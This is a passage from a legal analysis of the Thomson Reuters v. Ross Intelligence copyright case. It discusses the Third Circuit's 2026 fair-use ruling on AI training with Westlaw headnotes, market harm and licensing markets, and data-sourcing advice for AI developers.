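The comparison favored Thomson Reuters. UpCodes had to copy the standards to publish the law and gave the public something for free, while Ross could have managed without the headnotes and offered no free version of its service. *UpCodes* does help Ross on one point, because it confirms that a for-profit company can win the first factor while competing with the owner of the copied work. The law firm Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* called the decision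 a possible "double-edged sword" for Ross, because ASTM had lacked the proof of market harm that Thomson Reuters seemed able to offer.

### "Minimally transformative at best"

In September 2026 the Third Circuit reached Bibas's result on the first factor but conceded slightly more to Ross. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that training was an intermediate step that "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). But because the training benefited a legal research platform, and Westlaw's headnotes already served legal research, she called the use "minimally transformative at best".

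According to Brinsa, the panel also distinguished the Google Books precedent because Google's search tool had a different purpose from reading and could even lead people to buy the books, whereas Ross wanted to replace Westlaw. It distinguished the software cases mainly because the copying in them had been necessary. The drafters of Ross's training memos had used headnotes because they were "an easy way" to frame questions, and the panel answered that "ease is not a justification for copying".

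This opinion is stronger than Bibas's on the points that critics had attacked. The distinction from Google Books depends on headnotes being partly finding aids themselves, which means Ross used one finding aid to build another. A novel or history book exists for people to read, so an index to it does a different job.

Brinsa reports that the panel also described, in a footnote, how Ross tried to get into Westlaw with the credentials of a law firm that had invested in Ross, after being told that this broke Westlaw's terms. One employee posed as a solo practitioner, and another used a student account without revealing his employer. Bibas had said that bad faith would not change his conclusion. The panel said that good faith, to whatever extent it still matters, counted against Ross.

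### How far the reasoning reaches

Soon after the appeal decision, Madigan (2026) warned AI developers about it in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, published by the Copyright Alliance. Brinsa thinks that anyone who reads the decision as a ruling on ChatGPT "is reading something that isn't there", but adds that its method could apply more widely than its holding. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, lawyers expected litigants to test the decision's reach almost immediately.

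AI developers have good reason to worry about the panel's method. The panel asked what the trained product was for, rather than accepting training as a purpose in itself. That question would be awkward for a developer that sells an AI reference book trained on other reference books. The remark about ease could also hurt companies that took copyrighted text when other material was available.

The narrower reading is more convincing for the best-known generative AI cases. Most of the books, songs and news stories at issue are not finding aids, and a general chatbot has many uses that none of them serves. Developers also have a stronger necessity argument than Ross did. They can do without any single book, but they need an enormous amount of varied writing, and no free collection meets that need as well as free court opinions met Ross's. A court might still reject that argument if it thought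 older works and licensed text would be enough.

### Changing the company, then the product

Suppose an insurance company had built Ross's tool from the same training memos and given it only to its own lawyers. The company would not compete with Westlaw for customers, but the tool would still help lawyers find the law, and the headnotes would still have been merely convenient. Under the Third Circuit's reasoning, the use would still be minimally transformative. Sag's charge that Bibas confused the first factor with the fourth is therefore only partly right. Bibas did describe Ross's product as "a competing legal research tool", but the comparison of purposes works without the word "competing".

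The answer changes if the insurer uses the same memos to train software that flags ambiguous contract clauses. That software does not search for law, so the insurer could credibly argue that its use had a different purpose, and its reasons for choosing headnotes would matter less.

The first factor is harder to apply to a chatbot that writes its own summaries of the law. If a company trains one on headnotes and sells it to lawyers, its output serves the same purpose as the headnotes, and more directly than Ross's search results did. Writing new sentences might avoid copying in the output, but after *Warhol* it would not by itself give the training a new purpose. The company would probably fare worse than Ross on this factor, even though its product is generative and Ross's was not.

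The developer of a general chatbot trained on some headnotes among billions of other documents could cite *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. Thomson Reuters would reply that a court should look at the specific use, and that a lawyer who asks the chatbot for a point of law uses it in place of Westlaw. The judge would then have to decide whether the relevant purpose is the chatbot's whole range of tasks or the one task Westlaw's editors wrote the headnotes for.

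## Market harm, licensing and how AI developers obtain data

The fourth fair-use factor concerns the effect of the copying on the market for the original work. Ross could have cost Thomson Reuters money in three ways. Lawyers might have dropped Westlaw subscriptions for Ross's tool. Customers might have stopped paying for the headnotes themselves if Ross had supplied them or a substitute. And Thomson Reuters might have lost fees that AI developers would pay to train on headnotes.

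Commentators often conflated two kinds of market harm, although the evidence for the two was very different. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), for example, told clients in a single sentence that Ross had affected both the legal research business and Thomson Reuters's right to sell training data.

### Subscriptions, headnotes and licence fees

On subscriptions, Bibas relied on the agreed fact that the two companies competed. He concluded that Ross had meant to build a substitute for Westlaw, and he cited no figures for lost customers. On appeal, Montgomery-Reeves added that Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, that its executives hoped to replace Westlaw, and that some law firms switched.

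Ross's advertisements and the firms it won are good evidence of competition, but a rival can take customers without copying anything. If LegalEase had written every question from the court opinions rather than the headnotes, Ross could have run the same advertisements and perhaps won the same firms. The copying itself harmed Thomson Reuters only through the customers Ross gained because the headnotes made its tool better, cheaper or quicker to build. Bibas did not try to estimate how many customers that was.

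Ross argued that the relevant market was for headnotes alone, because it had copied headnotes and not all of Westlaw, and that no such market existed. Aistars and colleagues answered that the registered work is Westlaw. They wrote that anyone who took a few scenes from a film could escape liability if courts looked only at the market for the copied part. They also said that Westlaw originally contained only headnotes and added full opinions several years later.

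They are right about the film, but their answer does not fit well with Bibas's ruling that every headnote is a separate work with its own copyright. Together, the two would let Thomson Reuters rely on thousands of small works to prove infringement and on one large work to prove harm. Bibas did not rely on lost sales of headnotes, and Ross's customers never saw the headnotes.

Bibas offered the least evidence on licence fees. He called a potential market in "data to train legal AIs" obvious, but cited no deal, price or interested buyer. Ross had the burden of proof, and Bibas held that it had not produced enough facts to show that the market did not exist or would be unaffected. Sag summarised this as a finding that Ross had impaired the market, but Bibas found only that Ross had failed to rule the harm out.

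The legal-research companies that supported Ross objected in their *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* that market effect is a question of fact, which Bibas should have left for trial. Sterne Kessler reported that the judges at the appeal hearing also questioned whether the burden of proof should drive the analysis. Bibas was following the ordinary rule that a party with the burden must produce some evidence to get to trial. But because his finding rests on missing evidence, AI developers can learn little from it about whether anyone would have paid to train on headnotes.

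### The circularity objection

Ross and its supporters also argued that counting lost licence fees as harm is circular. The argument runs as follows:

1. A copier owes a licence fee only if the copying needed permission.
2. Copying that is fair use needs no permission.
3. So a court cannot know whether the owner lost a fee until it has decided whether the use was fair.
4. If the court counts the fee as harm while deciding that question, it has assumed the answer.

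Without some limit, the owner would win the fourth factor in every case, because every defendant in a fair-use case has declined to pay.

The fullest reply came in the brief of 26 November 2025 by Aistars and colleagues, fifteen copyright professors and scholars who said they had no direct interest in the outcome. They accepted that a court may not count the defendant's own unpaid fee by itself, but argued that it may count harm to "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed markets", a limit the federal appeals court in New York has used for decades.

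Two of that court's cases show how the limit works. In *Ringgold*, a television show displayed an artist's quilt without permission. The artist could point to a market for licensing her quilts to film and television, and a similar request she had turned down. In *TVEyes*, a company sold access to clips of Fox News. Its customers paid well, which suggested the company should have been willing to pay Fox.

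To show that a market in training data exists, the professors cited Google's deal with Reddit, worth $60 million a year, and the $40 million that the academic publisher Wiley earned from AI licensing in its 2025 financial year. They also cited a partnership between LexisNexis, Westlaw's main rival, and the legal AI company Harvey. Their example of a grant to Free Law Project, which sided with Ross in the appeal, to explore AI legal tools is weak evidence because a grant is not a licence sale.

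These deals show that AI companies will pay for text, but they came years after Ross's copying, and some of the money pays for more than permission. Reddit, for instance, gave OpenAI access to its data feed, which would be worth something even if training needed no licence.

The professors' limit stops owners from winning automatically, but it does not fully remove the circularity. If developers buy licences mainly because they are unsure whether training is fair use, and courts then treat those purchases as proof of a market, the developers' caution will have helped create the legal duty they were worried about. The Copyright Clearance Center, which sells collective licences, described much the same process as good news for owners, predicting that new agreements would make the burden harder for defendants to meet. Tech Policy Press' *How the Emerging Market for AI Training Data Is Eroding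 Big Tech's* makes the same point in its title.

### What the judges said about licensing markets

The California judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* both refused to count lost training fees. In *Bartz*, Alsup accepted that a market for such licences might develop, but held that the Copyright Act did not entitle the authors to it. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria held that counting fees for a transformative use would be circular, because the owner would then win this factor every time.

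Chhabria took another kind of harm, market dilution, more seriously. A model trained on books might produce so many competing books that authors sell fewer of their own, even if none of the new books copies theirs. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity, in a brief with the Writers Guild of America West, argued that the Third Circuit should recognise this harm, though it has little to do with Ross, whose tool did not generate any text.

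Chhabria's rule covers only transformative uses, which largely explains why the *Ross* courts could reach a different result. An owner has no claim to licensing fees for a transformative use. Owners can normally charge for other uses, so counting those fees as market harm is much less circular, and the fourth factor therefore depends heavily on the first.

In her introduction, Montgomery-Reeves wrote that Ross's use was unfair because Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose". The opinion addresses licensing only later. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) quotes the panel calling the market for licensing headnotes as AI training text "rapidly developing". The panel noted that Thomson Reuters was already training its own products on headnotes, and held that a lack of licences to other companies did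 not disprove the market.

That last point was a response to the argument Ross's lawyer made at the hearing that Ross was the only company to have used headnotes for AI. Thomson Reuters had replied that Ross's payment to LegalEase was evidence of a market. The payment shows that Ross would pay for training data, but it is weak evidence of what permission to use headnotes was worth, because Ross was buying questions and graded passages that LegalEase could have written without headnotes.

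The judges also compared the case with *Video Pipeline*, their court's 2003 decision against a company that streamed its own previews of Disney films. Disney used its trailers to promote those films, and the court thought this was enough to show a market that unauthorised previews could harm. The reference to Thomson Reuters's own AI products follows similar reasoning.

Mills overstates the decision in reporting that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The panel weighed four factors, and it had already found that Ross's use was minimally transformative and served a direct competitor. It did not say that a licensing market would rule out fair use when the use is highly transformative. Mills also wrongly says that the Third Circuit affirmed the ruling in *Bartz*, a California case that never came before that court.

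### An owner who refuses every licence

Thomson Reuters refused to license its content to Ross, so describing Ross's unpaid fee as the company's loss is odd. The professors replied that owners are free to refuse. They cited *Castle Rock*, in which the makers of *Seinfeld* won against the publisher of a trivia book even though they had shown little interest in publishing one. Their reply is a good answer to the claim that refusing a licence forfeits the copyright, but it does not show that Thomson Reuters lost a fee.

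Suppose a legal publisher refuses to license its summaries to anyone and never trains software on them, but a start-up trains on them anyway. The publisher has lost no fee, because it would never have sold a licence. A court applying Bibas's test might still find harm, because the test covers markets that creators "would in general develop or license others to develop", and other publishers do sell such licences. But the harm would then be the loss of income that the publisher had decided not to earn.

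If the start-up competes with the publisher, the publisher's real loss is subscriptions. If the start-up sells something unrelated, such as software that translates contracts, it is hard to find any loss. The circularity objection holds for this publisher.

The Supreme Court has treated a general unwillingness to license as a reason not to recognise a market. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), which concerned a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", it said that authors cannot claim a market in parodies of their own work because they so rarely permit them. A similar argument would have been weak for Ross. Publishers also rarely help direct rivals, but the Court did not want authors to control who may mock them, and a publisher that refuses to supply a competitor is not suppressing criticism.

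Thomson Reuters has a better claim than the imaginary publisher because it used headnotes in its own AI products and could license them to companies that do not compete with it. But when Ross copied them, Thomson Reuters mainly lost the advantage of having material that its rival lacked, which is valuable because it sells subscriptions. In a case between competitors, the lost licence fee therefore adds little to the harm the court has already counted.

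### Lawyers' advice on sourcing data

After the February 2025 ruling, lawyers advised AI developers to trace where their training data came from, check what contractors had copied, avoid using an established company's content to train a direct competitor, and buy licences. Ballard Spahr (2025) pointed out to clients that Ross had lost even though its finished product did not reproduce the headnotes. A developer cannot protect itself just by filtering what users see.

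The Ross case shows why using contractors is a risk for developers. Ross's contractor, LegalEase, told drafters not to paste in headnotes, but this did not prevent close copying. Some of the drafters worked for a subcontractor, Morae Global. On appeal, Ross did not dispute that it was responsible for what both companies had done, so the panel did not have to decide when a developer is responsible for its supplier's copying.

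Ross argued that any infringement was innocent, but that defence can only reduce damages, and Bibas held that it was unavailable because Westlaw's headnotes carry a copyright notice. A developer that buys training data would do better to compare a sample with the likely sources before training and to have the supplier promise to cover any claims, though that promise protects the developer only as far as the supplier can pay.

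The advice to buy licences is least useful to a company in Ross's position. An incumbent will often refuse to license its material to a start-up that wants to compete with it, as Thomson Reuters refused Ross, and the start-up will then have to write its own. For Ross, that would have meant drafting questions from the judicial opinions, which costs more but gives the developer training data that it owns.

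### Whether developers changed what they do

There is little clear evidence that the ruling changed developers' behaviour. Licensing deals have become more common, but the trend started earlier. The journal article *AI Litigation v Licensing* (2025) describes a series of deals between AI and media companies that began well before Bibas ruled. Tech Policy Press reported a month after the ruling that agencies were signing up authors, artists and video creators, and that image-licensing firms had formed a trade group the previous summer. Wiley earned its $40 million from AI licensing in a financial year that ended in April 2025, less than three months after the decision.

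Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors makes any later change in how developers obtain data harder to interpret. According to Mills, the settlement received final approval in July 2026 and required Anthropic to destroy its pirated files. It paid roughly $3,000 a book, which gave every developer a reason to check its data. But it concerned how Anthropic had obtained the books. Judge Alsup had already held that training on them was fair use and that Anthropic could buy printed books and scan them.

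The two cases call for different precautions. After the settlement, a cautious developer would delete pirated files and buy a copy of each book. Those steps would not have protected Ross, whose contractor took the headnotes from Westlaw itself rather than a pirate site. If developers start buying books, the settlement is a more likely cause than the Ross ruling. Legal start-ups would provide better evidence of the ruling's influence if they paid lawyers to write training questions from scratch or dropped data that came from a competitor.

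### The warnings from Ross and other developers

Six legal-research organisations, including the start-ups Paxton AI and Trellis Research and the non-profit Free Law Project, warned in a brief that the ruling would protect the existing market leaders. They said that many new tools need headnotes or similar material for training, and that producing an alternative would be extremely costly. They added that many legal technology developers are small and have limited ability to defend against even a meritless lawsuit.

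The worry about lawsuits is reasonable. Ross shut down years before any court had ruled on fair use, and the brief blames Thomson Reuters's suit. The potential damages are also hard to predict. An owner who registered a work in time can usually claim at least $750 per infringed work without proving any loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If each of the 2,243 headnotes counted as a separate work, the minimum would be about $1.7 million. But the statute treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, which could greatly reduce the total. Bibas left open whether Thomson Reuters would sue over individual headnotes or over the database as a whole.

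The claim about cost is less convincing. The professors pointed out that Westlaw's competitors already write their own headnotes. The brief itself quotes Thomson Reuters's chief executive, Steve Hasker, who told investors about "a new era of competition" and "a bunch of startups" roughly six months after Bibas's ruling. Evidently the ruling had not shut out competitors by then.

Ross told the Third Circuit that its use of headnotes had "radically promoted scientific progress" and increased access to justice, according to Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025). Courts can weigh such public benefits under the fourth fair use factor. Bibas had already answered that copyright itself serves the public, because it encourages people to build good research tools by letting them charge for their work.

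In March 2026 Ross added a national security argument for fair use. It told the judges that Anthropic's recent filings against the Defense Department, in a separate dispute, confirmed the importance of allowing AI to train on copyrighted material. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026), Ross called a finding of fair use "paramount" to national security because the government relies heavily on AI models that need training data.

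The national security argument has little to do with Ross, whose search engine for court opinions had shut down years earlier. Even for the models the government does use, the argument does not explain why copyright owners should go unpaid. Federal law already lets the government authorise contractors to use copyrighted works on its behalf, and the owner can then claim compensation but cannot stop the use. National security might justify a similar rule for some AI training.

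In September 2026, Ross also cited a Justice Department statement on AI to support its fair-use defence. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support Ross, as Law360 reported in *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The department's views do not bind courts, and the panel ruled against Ross later that month.
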